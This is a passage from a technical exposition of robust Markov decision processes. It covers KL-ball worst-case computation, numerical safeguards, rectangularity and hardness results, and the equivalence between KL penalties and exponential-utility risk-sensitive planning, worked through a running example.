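Since the divergence falls as λ rises, g has a single peak, and bisection finds it. The planner computes the tilted distribution and its divergence at the midpoint of an interval of λ values. If the divergence is larger than δ, the tilt is too strong and the planner continues with the upper half of the interval. If it is smaller, the planner continues with the lower half.

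Iyengar shows that the solution lies between 0 and Δ/δ, where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of V. In the running example at δ = 0.1, this interval runs from 0 to 100. The first three trials, at λ = 50, 25 and 12.5, give divergences of 0.002, 0.009 and 0.043, all too small. The fourth, at 6.25, gives 0.235, which is too large. The fifth, at 9.375, gives 0.086, which is too small, so the search continues between 6.25 and 9.375.

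A planner can start from a narrower interval for λ. A quantity with range Δ has variance at most Δ²/4, which together with the derivative of the divergence given earlier implies λ ≤ Δ/√(8δ), or 11.2 in the example. The narrower interval saves only about three trials here, but it saves more as δ shrinks.

Each trial takes a number of operations proportional to n, the number of possible next states. To find the worst-case value to within ε, Iyengar's bound on the number of trials is

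log₂( Δ · max{δ, |δ + log p|} / (2εδ) ),

rounded up. For the running example and ε = 0.001, this comes to 17. Nilim and El Ghaoui give a cost of the same form, n log(v_max/ε), where v_max is an upper limit on the value function.

The search can stop earlier because each trial gives a bound on the worst-case value. For any λ > 0, g(λ) is a lower bound. If the divergence of P_λ is at most δ, then P_λ is in the ball and its expected value is an upper bound. At λ = 9.375 these bounds are 7.427 and 7.559. Both are below 8, so a planner who only has to choose between the two actions can stop at the fifth trial.

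Errors in the inner problem build up over time. To find a plan within ε of the optimum with discount factor γ, Nilim and El Ghaoui require each inner minimum to be accurate to within (1 − γ)ε/(2γ). With γ = 0.98 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.0001. This accuracy adds little work because the number of trials grows only logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks.

Iyengar's own timings are less encouraging. He tested chi-square sets, for which the inner problem requires sorting the next states by value, and found that robust and ordinary value iteration needed about the same number of sweeps. With 500 states, the robust version took about 8.8 seconds and the ordinary one 4.7. With 2,000 states, it took 650 seconds against 136, nearly five times as long, even though sorting adds only a logarithmic factor. He called these results preliminary and had not optimised either program, so they are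 weak evidence of how long a good implementation of the KL search would take.

### Numerical trouble

A direct implementation of the formula can fail on ordinary problems because, in double-precision arithmetic, exp(x) overflows when x is above about 709 and rounds to zero when x is below about −745. Suppose the two outcomes of the risky action are worth 8,010 and 8,000 instead of 10 and 0. The optimal λ is still 8.81, but both exponents are near −908. The computer rounds both exponentials to zero, so the logarithm of their average is minus infinity. If the values are large and negative, as with accumulated costs, the exponentials overflow instead.

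The usual remedy is to subtract the lowest value first. With V_min as the lowest value that has positive nominal probability,

−λ log E_P0[ exp(−V/λ) ] = V_min − λ log E_P0[ exp(−(V − V_min)/λ) ].

All exponents are now zero or negative, and the worst outcome contributes exactly p to the average, so the average lies between p and 1. Other terms may still round to zero, but only when they are too small to matter.

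Values of λ near zero need separate treatment because the formula divides by λ. Before starting the search, the planner can add up the nominal probability p of the worst outcomes and compare it with exp(−δ). If p is at least exp(−δ), the answer is V_min and no search is needed. Rounding errors can make equally bad outcomes look slightly different, which makes p too small and pushes the search toward a tiny λ. Treating all values within a small tolerance of the minimum as equal prevents this and changes the answer by no more than the tolerance.

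When the radius is very small, λ is huge, and the usual expression for the divergence of P_λ, −log Z − E_{P_λ}[V]/λ, subtracts two nearly equal numbers and loses most of its accurate digits. The small-radius approximation is very accurate in this range, so the planner can use it and skip the search.

All these remedies assume that the planner knows P0. If it has only samples from P0, the logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average, and careful arithmetic doesn't remove that bias.

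### Faster methods and other divergences

Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2022), in *Robust φ-Divergence MDPs*, turn the search around. Instead of fixing the radius and looking for the worst value, they fix a trial value β and compute the smallest divergence that brings the expected value down to β. For relative entropy the answer is

max_{α ≥ 0} { −αβ − log E_P0[ exp(−αV) ] },

where α plays the part of 1/λ. For the risky action and β = 8, the maximum is at α = 0.081 and equals 0.0444, the radius at which the planner's choice switches. A practitioner may find this number more useful than a worst-case value, since it measures how wrong the nominal model has to be before the safe action becomes the better choice.

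Ho and colleagues needed this form because they let all the actions in a state share one divergence budget. For each trial β, their algorithm computes the smallest divergence for each action, adds these up and compares the sum with the budget. If the sum is within the budget, the worst-case value is at most β. An outer bisection then finds the lowest β for which this holds. With S states and A actions, and ignoring the terms for accuracy, a full sweep takes on the order of S²A log A operations, compared with about S²A for an ordinary sweep when every state can follow every other.

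On randomly generated problems, Ho and colleagues compared their method with MOSEK, a commercial solver for general convex problems. To find the smallest divergence for one action with 1,000 next states, their method took 0.20 milliseconds and MOSEK took 48. For a full sweep with 300 states and 300 actions, their method took 0.18 seconds and MOSEK took 216 seconds, about 1,200 times as long. They also compared their method with a specialised first-order method, which replaces exact minimisation with many quick approximate steps and takes more of them in each successive sweep. Their method was about eight times as fast as the first-order method in the third sweep and more than twenty times as fast in the fifth.

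These large speed-ups apply to shared budgets, where the actions in a state depend on each other. They don't carry over to a planner who gives each action its own KL ball, because the search over λ already takes only about n operations for each value tried, and nobody would use a general-purpose solver.

The approach of Ho and colleagues covers a whole family of sets, those based on φ-divergences, which average a convex function φ of the ratio P(i)/P0(i) under P0. Relative entropy, total variation and the chi-square distance all belong to it, and so does D(P0||P), the divergence behind the likelihood region. For that one, if β is above V_min, the smallest divergence that brings the expected value down to β is

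max_{0 ≤ α ≤ 1} E_P0[ log( 1 + α (V − β)/(β − V_min) ) ].

In the running example with β = 8, the maximum is 0.0367, at α = 0.5, so a planner who uses the likelihood region switches to the safe action at a slightly smaller radius.

For total variation and the chi-square distance, sorting the next states by value gives the exact answer. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (2018), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, uses a similar structure in sets that limit the sum of absolute changes in probability. Its algorithm starts from a set that contains only the nominal model and tracks the worst distribution as the set grows. This distribution moves in a straight line except at a finite number of radii, where it changes direction, so the algorithm can jump from one of these radii to the next. In a KL ball, the worst distribution moves along a curve as the radius grows, so the planner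 has to approximate λ numerically.

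## Deciding how errors may combine across states and actions

The search over λ finds the worst next-state distribution for one action in one state. The planner still has to decide whether the worst distributions for all states and actions can occur at once. If they can, the robust Bellman update gives the right answer with little extra computation. If an error in one state limits the errors in others, the update can be far too pessimistic, and the exact problem may be too hard to solve.

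### Three kinds of uncertainty set

A set 𝒫 of transition models is (s,a)-rectangular if it is a product of sets 𝒫(s,a), one for each state-action pair. The robust Bellman update assumes this structure. The standard example is a separate KL ball around each row of the nominal model.

An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if it is a product of one set per state. The transition distributions for different actions in the same state may restrict each other, but those in different states may not. The divergence budgets of Ho and colleagues, which all the actions in a state share, produce sets of this kind. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. In a non-rectangular set, the transition distributions in different states restrict each other.

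Grand-Clément describes a simple test for whether an uncertainty set is s-rectangular. Any two models from the set can be combined into a third that follows one of them in some states and the other in the remaining states. The set is s-rectangular exactly when it contains every model built this way.

Many realistic sets fail this test. For example, the failure rate of one machine part may affect transitions in hundreds of states, and it has the same value in all of them. A set defined by a single limit on the total divergence over all states also fails, because a large error in one state reduces the error allowed in the others.

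### What independence costs

Suppose a process visits state A and then state B, with no discounting. A gamble in A pays 10 with probability p, and a gamble in B pays 10 with probability 1 − p. Both depend on the same unknown p, which has a nominal value of 0.5. A KL ball of radius 0.0201 allows p to range from 0.4 to 0.6. The expected total is 10p + 10(1 − p) = 10 for every p.

With a rectangular uncertainty set, nature can choose p = 0.4 in A and p = 0.6 in B. Each gamble is then worth 4, for a total of 8. The planner would therefore take a certain 9 over the two gambles, although together they are worth 10 under every value of p it considers possible. It gives up 1 without gaining any protection, because p can't differ between A and B.

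Iyengar illustrates the problem with an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the proportions are. Let b be the chance of blue. The ball is not green with probability 1/3 + b, and a ball that is not green is red with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + b). These multiply to 1/3, the chance of red.

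A rectangular nature can use one value b for the announcement and another value b′ for the final colour. The chance of red becomes

(1/3) · (1/3 + b)/(1/3 + b′).

If b and b′ can each lie anywhere between 0 and 2/3, this ranges from 1/9 to 1. A bet that pays 90 on red has an expected value of 30, but the rectangular planner values it at 10.

Rectangularity does no harm when nature would make the same choice in every state. If both gambles in the earlier example paid 10 with probability p, nature would choose 0.4 in both states, whether or not the two had to match. The harm arises when a change in the shared quantity hurts the planner in one state and helps in another.

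### From the product condition to the Bellman equation

Iyengar states rectangularity as a condition on whole paths. Let the process last N steps and fix a policy π. The set of path distributions that nature can produce against π must be a product,

𝒯^π = 𝒯₀ × 𝒯₁ × … × 𝒯_{N−1},

where 𝒯_t contains every way of assigning to each history up to step t a next-state distribution from the set for the current state and action. Whatever nature does at one step, all its options at later steps stay open. This covers time as well as states and actions, so nature may also choose differently when the process returns to a state.

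His proof of the robust Bellman equation works backwards from the last step. Let V^π_n(h) be the lowest expected reward that nature can force from step n on, after history h. Nature chooses a distribution p for step n and a plan Q for all later steps. The reward r_n at step n depends only on p, so

V^π_n(h) = min_p min_Q E_p[ r_n + E_Q[later rewards] ] = min_p E_p[ r_n + min_Q E_Q[later rewards] ].

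The second equality needs the product condition. With the minimum inside the expectation, nature can choose a different continuation for each next state, which can lower the value. Under the product condition nature already had this freedom, so the two expressions are equal. The inner minimum is then V^π_{n+1}, the worst-case value from the next step on. The equality fails in the example with states A and B, where the minimum of the sum is 10 and the sum of the minima is 8.

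The planner now chooses the policy. Let V*_{n+1} be the best worst-case value from the next step on. No continuation is worth more than V*_{n+1}, so the best value at step n is at most

max min_p E_p[ r_n + V*_{n+1} ],

where the maximum is over the planner's choices at step n. For any ε > 0 the planner can also pick, after every history, a continuation worth at least V*_{n+1} − ε. The best value at step n is therefore at least the same expression minus ε. Since ε can be as small as one likes, the two are equal.

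The planner might randomise over actions. But nature chooses a distribution for each action separately, so a randomising planner gets a weighted average of the actions' worst-case values, which never exceeds the largest of them. One action chosen for certain is enough. Finally, the reward at the end depends only on the last state. If V*_{n+1} depends only on the state at step n + 1, then V*_n depends only on the state at step n, so the planner can ignore the rest of the history. The result is the robust Bellman equation,

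V_n(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s,a)} E_p[ r_n + V_{n+1} ].

This is the proof that Iyengar found missing from Nilim and El Ghaoui's 2002 report. He also complained that they, like everyone who had worked on the subject before them, had not recognised the role of rectangularity, and he held that the recursion gives the robust value if and only if the product condition holds. The "only if" is too strong as a claim about a single problem, because the recursion can give the robust value even when the product condition fails, as in the version with two matching gambles. In their 2003 paper, Nilim and El Ghaoui define nature's options as a product over actions and times, with a separate set for each row of the transition matrix. This notation builds in independence without stating it as an assumption that a reader could question.

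### Robust value iteration

When there is no last step and the discount factor γ is below 1, the planner needs a single value function that satisfies the equation in every state. Applying one robust Bellman update to V gives a new function, LV. Its value in each state is the maximum, over actions, of the reward plus γ times the worst expected value of V at the next step.

This update is a γ-contraction, which means that it shrinks the largest difference between any two value functions to at most γ times its original size. Suppose two value functions U and V differ by at most d in any state. Their expected values under any distribution p then also differ by at most d. Under the p that minimizes V's expected value, U's expected value is at most d above V's minimum, and U's own minimum can't be higher than that. The same argument with U and V swapped shows that the two minima differ by at most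 d. Multiplying by γ reduces this bound to γd, and taking the best action in each state can't increase it, so LU and LV differ by at most γd.

Exactly one value function V* therefore satisfies V = LV, and repeated updates approach it from any starting point. To confirm that V* is the robust value, Iyengar applies the equation n times. This gives the worst-case reward of the first n steps plus a remainder of order γⁿ, which vanishes as n grows.

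Robust value iteration then runs as follows.

1. Choose a tolerance ε and any starting guess V.
2. For every state and action, find the worst expected value of V over 𝒫(s,a), and compute V′ = LV.
3. If V′ differs from V by less than (1 − γ)ε/(4γ) in every state, stop. Otherwise replace V by V′ and return to step 2.
4. In each state, choose the action that attains the maximum when the update is applied to V′.

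The stopping rule comes from the contraction. Let c be the largest change in the last sweep. The distance from V′ to V* is at most γ times the distance from V to V*, which is at most c plus the distance from V′ to V*. Rearranging gives

distance from V′ to V* ≤ γc/(1 − γ) < ε/4.

By the same reasoning, the chosen policy's worst-case value is within ε/4 of V′, so it is within ε/2 of the best possible. Iyengar also lets the planner choose any action whose worst-case value is within ε/2 of the maximum, and claims that the policy is still within ε of the optimum. That allows too much slack, because a shortfall of ε/2 at every step can add up to ε/(2(1 − γ)). The slack at each step must be no more than (1 − γ)ε/2.

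The contraction also explains why Iyengar's robust runs needed about 150 sweeps, roughly as many as his ordinary runs. His test problems had rewards between 0 and 10 and γ = 0.9, and he stopped when the values changed by less than 10⁻⁶. Starting from V = 0, the first sweep changes the values by at most 10, and each later change is at most 0.9 times the one before, so 154 sweeps are enough. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the uncertainty set, and in his tests the number of sweeps hardly changed as he raised the confidence level from 5% to 95%.

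Policy iteration also extends to the robust problem. It requires the worst-case value of a fixed policy, which Satia and Lave computed by fixing nature's distributions, solving for the policy's value, letting nature choose the worst distributions for that value, and repeating. Iyengar objected that they hadn't shown that this converges. Grand-Clément's treatment shows that it does. Once the planner's policy is fixed, nature faces its own decision process with the same states, where its actions are the available distributions and its aim is to minimize the value. Satia and Lave's procedure is ordinary policy iteration on this process, so each round multiplies the error by at most γ.

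Linear programming, the other classical method for ordinary decision processes, can't be applied directly to the robust problem. The usual program requires V(s) to be at least the value of every action. In the robust version, each action's value is a minimum over distributions, which makes the feasible region nonconvex.

### An opponent that can change its mind

The product condition lets nature choose a new distribution every time the process returns to the same state and action. Iyengar calls this the dynamic model. In his static model, nature picks one distribution for each state-action pair at the start and keeps it. The static model is usually closer to planners' view that the transition probabilities are fixed but unknown. Nilim and El Ghaoui point out that confidence sets are also much easier to derive for a fixed transition matrix. But they found the game against a static nature hard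 to solve over a finite horizon, so they derived their sets from the static model and then solved the dynamic model to get a pessimistic bound on the static one.

Iyengar proves that, over an infinite horizon, this substitution does not change the worst-case value of any stationary policy, meaning one that always treats the same state in the same way. A dynamic nature can do everything a static one can, so it does at least as much damage. It does no more damage against a stationary policy because, each time the process returns to state s, the planner acts as before and the future looks the same, so the distribution that was worst on the last visit is still worst.

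Nilim and El Ghaoui go further in a corollary, showing that the optimal value is the same whether the planner, nature, both or neither may vary their choices over time. With a finite horizon of N steps, the static and dynamic values can differ because the time left changes between visits to a state, but with discounting the gap shrinks geometrically at rate γ as N grows.

A planner facing a fixed unknown model can also learn from what happens. Grand-Clément gives an example with a start state and two actions. One action leads to a good state with reward 1, the other leads to a bad state with reward 0, and both states lead back to the start. The two candidate models disagree about which action leads to the good state. The best stationary policy tosses a fair coin on every visit to the start and is worth γ/(2(1 − γ²)), or 2.37 with γ = 0.9. A planner who tosses the coin once, sees which state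 follows and then sticks with the good action gets 4.29, out of a possible 4.74.

For KL balls, some stationary policy is optimal in worst-case value against a static nature, contrary to Iyengar's conclusion. Suppose nature in the last example may choose any probability that the first action is the good one, not just 0 or 1. It then chooses 1/2, so both actions lead to the good state half the time, there is nothing to learn, and every policy is worth 2.37. Grand-Clément proves that a stationary policy achieves the best worst-case value whenever the set is closed, convex and s-rectangular, even if the planner may use the whole history. This is because nature has a single worst model to which the planner's best response is an ordinary stationary policy.

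Learning is still useful when the true model is not the worst one. Suppose the planner faces the running example repeatedly, with a KL ball of radius 0.1. The robust plan takes the safe 8 every time. If the risky action's true chance of success were 0.743, the lowest value in the ball, trying it 100 times would lose about 57 in expectation relative to the safe action. If the true chance were 0.9, the trials would gain 100 in expectation, and the planner could then gain an average of 1 in every later round. The robust criterion depends only on the first case, so it gives the planner no reason to experiment.

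How much this matters depends on how often states recur and how fast conditions change. Iyengar compares road networks with data networks. A driver takes so long to return to a junction that the delays may well have changed, so the dynamic model is reasonable for a road network. In a data network, packets return to a node long before conditions change, so it makes little sense to let nature choose again at every visit.

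### When the actions in a state share an error

An s-rectangular set suits problems where the same disturbance affects every action. For example, a shop's demand tonight does not depend on how much stock the owner ordered. With such a set, however, the best policy may need to be randomised.

The two gambles from the earlier example can also be alternative actions in a single state. Action L pays 10 with probability p and action R pays 10 with probability 1 − p, where p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Always choosing L is worth 4 in the worst case, when p = 0.4, and so is always choosing R, when p = 0.6. A planner who tosses a fair coin to choose between them gets 5 in expectation whatever p is. With an (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set, p could be 0.4 for L and 0.6 for R at the same time, so the coin toss would also be worth only 4 in the worst case.

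Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that this happens in full decision processes, with an example in which every optimal policy randomises. The Bellman equation for s-rectangular sets therefore has the planner choose probabilities q(a) for the actions:

V(s) = max_q min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s)} Σ_a q(a) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|a) V(s′) ].

The update is still a γ-contraction, so value iteration works as before, but each update now requires solving a small game. Grand-Clément shows that the planner never has to mix more than d + 1 actions in a state, where d is the dimension of nature's set there. With the single unknown p, two actions are enough. The probabilities can be irrational even in tiny problems. In one of his examples, with two states and two actions, the planner has to choose one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

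The benefit of the coin depends on when nature moves. Nature knows the planner's probabilities but has to fix p before the coin lands. If it could see which action came up, both actions would be worth 4 again. This order is realistic for an estimation error, because the true p doesn't depend on the coin. A planner may still have other reasons to avoid randomising. Grand-Clément mentions medical treatment, where a doctor would struggle to explain choosing between two therapies at random.

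### Sets that are not rectangular

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case value of a given policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément presents a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a route through a network can visit every node exactly once and return to its start. That problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also solve a huge class of problems that have no known fast method.

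In the proof, the n nodes are the states and the planner has no choices. Only the starting node gives a reward, which is 1, so nature minimizes the planner's value by delaying each return as long as possible. It may choose any transition probabilities along the links of the network, provided that the probabilities into each node add up to 1. This condition links the choices at different states and implies that the average time to return is at most n steps. If the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, nature can make every return take exactly n steps, and the planner's worst-case value is 1/(1 − γⁿ). If it has no such cycle, the worst-case value is higher. Computing the worst-case value therefore determines whether a Hamiltonian cycle exists.

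Finding the best policy can be hard even when evaluating one is easy. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, studies sets that contain only two models, so a planner can find a policy's worst case by computing two ordinary values. His first proof starts from a list of whole numbers and has the planner choose one of two actions at each step. Under one model, the first action incurs a loss equal to the next number on the list and the second incurs none. The other model swaps these losses. A policy that doesn't randomise splits the list into two groups, and its worst-case loss is the larger of the two sums. Minimising this loss therefore determines whether the list splits into two groups with equal sums, which is a well-known hard problem.

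In this example, a planner who tosses a coin at every step has an expected cost of exactly half the total, so the difficulty disappears when policies can be randomised. Li gives a second construction in which randomised policies are also hard to optimise. Both results concern policies that depend only on the current state and time. In the first construction, a planner who remembered the first cost would know which model was true.

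These results don't apply to some structured sets. Goyal and Grand-Clément, in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), write every row of the transition matrix as a weighted mixture of a few common distributions, called factors. The weights are known, and nature chooses each factor from its own set. If the weights are nonnegative, the worst case gives each factor its lowest possible expected value, whichever state is using it. The same choice of factors is therefore worst for every state, so a Bellman equation holds and the planner doesn't need to randomise.

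This also means that a factor model can't remove the pessimism in the example with states A and B. There, a higher p helps in one state and hurts in the other, and representing both rows with one factor would require a negative weight. A factor model can still lead to a much less cautious plan, because data from many states help estimate each factor, so the uncertainty sets can be smaller.

Another approach limits how many states nature may distort. Suppose the planner faces the choice in the running example once in each of five states, with a KL ball of radius 0.1 in each. Under rectangularity, the five risky actions are worth about 37 in total, so the planner takes the safe actions, which are worth 40. If nature can distort only one of the five states, the risky actions are worth 4 × 9 + 7.43, or about 43.4, and the planner chooses them. When the planner can observe the distortions, it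 can add the number still allowed to the state and solve the enlarged problem by dynamic programming.

The k-rectangular sets of Mannor, Mebel and Xu generalise this idea. After nature has chosen in some states, its remaining options in the others form one of at most k sets. The planner tracks which set applies, which multiplies the number of states by up to k. An ordinary rectangular set has k = 1. A divergence budget that nature can divide in any proportions isn't k-rectangular, because it leaves infinitely many possible remainders.

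For other non-rectangular sets, a planner can try policy-gradient methods, which change the action probabilities in small steps that improve the worst-case value. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) offers two ways to find the worst model for the current policy. The first adds random noise to the search to escape local minima, and it finds the true worst case but is slow. The second is fast but approximate, and its error grows with a measure of how far the set is from rectangular.

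Gradient steps on the policy can also fail. Proofs that gradient methods work usually rely on gradient dominance, which implies that a policy is optimal if no small change can improve it. Li constructs a three-step problem with two models in which this property fails. One policy has a worst-case expected cost of 0, and every small change raises that cost, but another policy achieves −1. A gradient method that starts near the first policy gets stuck there.

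Even with rectangular transition sets, the problem can be hard if the costs are also uncertain. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that with an (s,a)-rectangular set of transitions and a finite list of possible cost functions, even finding an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard. The costs in different states are linked because a single choice from the list sets them all.

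Hardness proofs describe the worst problems in a class, which may be unlike the ones planners meet. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that the general hardness result for evaluating policies needs very large uncertainty sets with many constraints. The paper studies sets with a small radius and one limit on the total size of the error over all states. It compares them to packing a knapsack with a small capacity, which is much easier than the general problem. The analogy is plausible, but it does not prove that such problems are always easy. The paper also measures errors with an Lp norm, such as the sum of absolute changes, rather than with relative entropy.

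### When the game and the fixed model agree

*Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) distinguishes the static formulation, in which nature picks a transition model before the process starts, from a game in which the planner and nature both choose at every step, knowing the history so far. The game has its own dynamic-programming equations for any closed set of models, rectangular or not.

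This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the game can be a different problem from the static formulation. In the example with states A and B, nature can play the model with p = 0.4 while the process is in A and switch to the model with p = 0.6 when it reaches B. Both models belong to the original, non-rectangular set. The game therefore has a value of 8, compared with 10 for the static formulation.

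Li and Shapiro show that the two values agree under a condition that covers (s,a)-rectangular, s-rectangular and factor-based sets. The Bellman equation for the static problem then follows from the one for the game, without a separate proof for each kind of set. They also show that a planner can rewrite any problem with a factor-based set as one with an s-rectangular set. Li later concludes from their work that, more generally, whenever dynamic programming solves the static problem, some s-rectangular set gives the same optimal value and policy. A planner who wants a Bellman equation on the original states therefore has to accept an opponent that chooses separately in each state. If that opponent is too pessimistic, the planner can add information to the state, as with k-rectangular sets, or give up exact dynamic programming.

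## Replacing the ball by a penalty: the exponential certainty equivalent

The planner can let nature choose any next-state distribution P, with a fixed penalty of θ per nat of divergence, instead of limiting the divergence to δ nats at each state and action. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent place the two approaches in different families of decision theory, with max-min preferences for a planner who has a set of models and variational preferences for one who uses a penalty.

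### The penalised Bellman update

With a penalty, the planner solves

V(s) = max_a min_P [ r(s,a) + γ( E_P[V] + θ D(P||P0) ) ],

where P0 is the nominal next-state distribution after action a in state s. The Donsker–Varadhan formula gives the minimum over P directly, so

V(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ·( −θ log E_P0[ exp(−V/θ) ] ) ].

The term in round brackets is the exponential certainty equivalent of V. An agent with utility −exp(−x/θ) for an amount x is indifferent between a sure amount c and the random value V when exp(−c/θ) = E_P0[exp(−V/θ)], and solving for c gives the same term. The penalty coefficient θ therefore also measures the agent's risk tolerance.

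For the risky action in the running example, the certainty equivalent is −θ log(0.9 exp(−10/θ) + 0.1). The table splits it into the expected value under the model nature chooses and the penalty for that model.

| Price θ | Nature's probability of the bad outcome | Expected value under nature's model | Penalty θD | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.155 | 8.45 | 0.29 | 8.74 |
| 10 | 0.232 | 7.68 | 0.73 | 8.41 |
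| 6.63 | 0.334 | 6.66 | 1.34 | 8.00 |
| 5 | 0.451 | 5.49 | 2.04 | 7.53 |
| 2 | 0.943 | 0.57 | 3.92 | 4.49 |

The planner switches to the safe action when θ falls below about 6.63. At θ = 10 it still takes the risky action, even though that action is worth only 7.68 under the model that nature chooses, which is less than the safe action is worth. That model is 0.073 nats from the nominal one, so the penalty adds 10 × 0.073 = 0.73. The total of 8.41 exceeds the value of the safe action.

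For large θ, the certainty equivalent is approximately the nominal mean minus the variance divided by 2θ (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023, *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*). Here that gives 9 − 4.5/θ, which would put the switch at θ = 4.5. Like the small-radius formula for the ball, this approximation is too optimistic because the bad outcome is rare and severe.

The penalty also gives a different kind of guarantee. For any model P,

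E_P[V] ≥ −θ log E_P0[ exp(−V/θ) ] − θ D(P||P0),

since nature could have chosen P and didn't do better with it. At θ = 10, the risky action is worth at least 8.41 minus 10 for every nat between the truth and the nominal model. If the true chance of failure is 0.2, which is 0.0444 nats away, the bound is 7.97 and the true value is 8. A ball guarantees one fixed value for every model inside it and nothing outside. The guarantee from a penalty weakens steadily as the true model moves away from the nominal one.

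Computing the update takes one pass over the possible next states, with no search for a multiplier. Like the update for a ball, it is a γ-contraction, so value iteration still converges. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, prove that the update has exactly one fixed point, that this fixed point is the value of the game against a penalised nature, and that neither side gains by varying its choices over time.

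### When the penalty and the ball agree

The update for a KL ball of radius δ has almost the same form:

V(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ·( −λ log E_P0[ exp(−V/λ) ] − λδ ) ].

But here λ is the multiplier that solves the ball problem for this state, this action and the current value function, and the formula subtracts λδ.

For an action with an uncertain outcome and a radius below the threshold at which the worst outcome becomes certain, nature chooses the same distribution in both versions exactly when λ = θ, that is, when the tilted distribution P_θ is δ nats from P0. The penalised value is still higher by θδ, which can change the plan. At a radius of 0.0444, the multiplier for the risky action is 12.3, its worst-case value is 8 and the two actions tie. If the planner instead uses a penalty with θ = 12.3, nature again raises the chance of failure to 0.2, but the certainty equivalent is 8 + 12.3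 × 0.0444 = 8.55, so the planner prefers the risky action.

If the multiplier equaled θ at every state and action, every update would subtract the same amount, so the two value functions would differ by the constant γθδ/(1 − γ) and the best policy would be the same. But the multiplier can't equal θ everywhere if even one action has a certain outcome. In the example, nature can't lower the value of the safe action, so that action's multiplier is zero. The ball update therefore subtracts nothing from the safe action and λδ from the risky one.

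In general, matching the penalised problem exactly with balls requires a separate radius for each state and action, and a change to the rewards. Let V be the value function that solves the penalised problem, and let δ(s,a) be the divergence of the tilted distribution P_θ at that V. A planner who uses balls of radius δ(s,a) and adds γθδ(s,a) to each reward gets the same V and the same policy. In the running example at θ = 10, the radius is 0.073 for the risky action and zero for the safe one. The radius thus depends on how much the next state matters to the planner, as well as on how well the data determine its probability.

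Zhang and colleagues fit the ball into their framework by treating it as a penalty that is zero inside the ball and infinite outside, so their equivalence theorem covers both versions. The KL penalty corresponds to the exponential certainty equivalent, and the KL ball corresponds to the entropic value-at-risk.

### Stakes and units

A planner with a KL ball can switch from dollars to cents without changing the plan. With a penalty, multiplying all rewards by c has the same effect on the plan as dividing θ by c. Suppose θ = 10 and all values in the running example double, so that the risky action leads to 20 or 0 and the safe one is worth 16. The certainty equivalent of the risky action is now 15.06, so the planner switches from the risky action to the safe one. If all values shrink instead, the planner becomes almost indifferent to risk. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state this as a limit, showing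 that the certainty equivalent per unit of reward approaches the nominal mean as the stakes go to zero. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) makes the related point that the exponential criterion isn't a coherent risk measure.

The same sensitivity appears within a single problem when one outcome is much worse than the others. In the version of the example with a crash worth −100 and a nominal crash probability of 0.001, the risky action's worst-case value was 4.76 in a KL ball of radius 0.1. With penalty coefficient θ = 10, tilting multiplies the crash's weight by exp(10), or about 22,000. The minimizing distribution makes the crash 98% likely and incurs a KL penalty of about 67, so the certainty equivalent falls to −31. The planner would choose the risky action only if θ were above about 33.

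Whether this is a fault depends on what the penalty represents. Someone who can't afford a large loss may reasonably become more cautious as the stakes rise. But the error in an estimated probability doesn't depend on the currency or the size of the prize, so a ball describes estimation error more naturally. A planner who uses a penalty to represent estimation error has to choose θ in units of reward and change it whenever the rewards change.

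Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, tested how the penalty coefficient affects behaviour on a small grid with a cliff. Each step had a cost of 1 and a fall had a cost of 30. The shortest route to the goal ran beside the cliff, where the agent slipped with probability 0.02. With a coefficient of 10,000, the learned policy resembled the risk-neutral one, which kept close to the cliff. With a coefficient of 0.1, the learned policies took safer routes. The two coefficients differ by a factor of 100,000, so the experiment confirms the direction of the effect but gives little idea of where the behaviour changes.

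### Total reward without discounting

For a process that ends after N steps and has no discounting, the recursion collapses into a single formula. Fix a policy, let V_t be its penalised value from step t on, and define W_t = exp(−V_t/θ). Dividing the update by −θ and exponentiating gives

W_t = exp(−r_t/θ) · E_P0[ W_{t+1} ].

Each step multiplies by another exponential of the reward, and W_N = 1 because nothing remains to be earned. Substituting from the last step back to the first gives W_0 = E_P0[exp(−(r_0 + … + r_{N−1})/θ)], so

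V_0 = −θ log E_P0[ exp(−total reward/θ) ].

Howard and Matheson (1972) introduced this criterion in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. Their planner trusts the transition probabilities completely and maximises the certainty equivalent of the total reward, with constant risk aversion.

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, made the connection between the two models explicit for finite horizons without discounting. He calls a robust problem and a risk-sensitive one equivalent if the best action is the same in every state, whatever the parameters of the process. By this definition, minimising E[exp(aC)] for a total cost C and a risk aversion a > 0 is equivalent to minimising the worst-case expected cost when nature pays for the expected relative entropy of its transitions. (His formulas print the price as a, but the variational formula requires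 1/a.)

He also extended the result to random immediate costs. The planner first replaces each random cost with its own certainty equivalent and then applies the exponential criterion to the total. In the matching robust problem, nature can distort the cost distributions as well as the transitions, and a penalty applies to each distortion. For hard limits on distortion instead of a penalty, he showed that a planner who is robust over the uncertainty sets that correspond to conditional value-at-risk makes the same choices as one who trusts the nominal model and applies that risk measure at every step.

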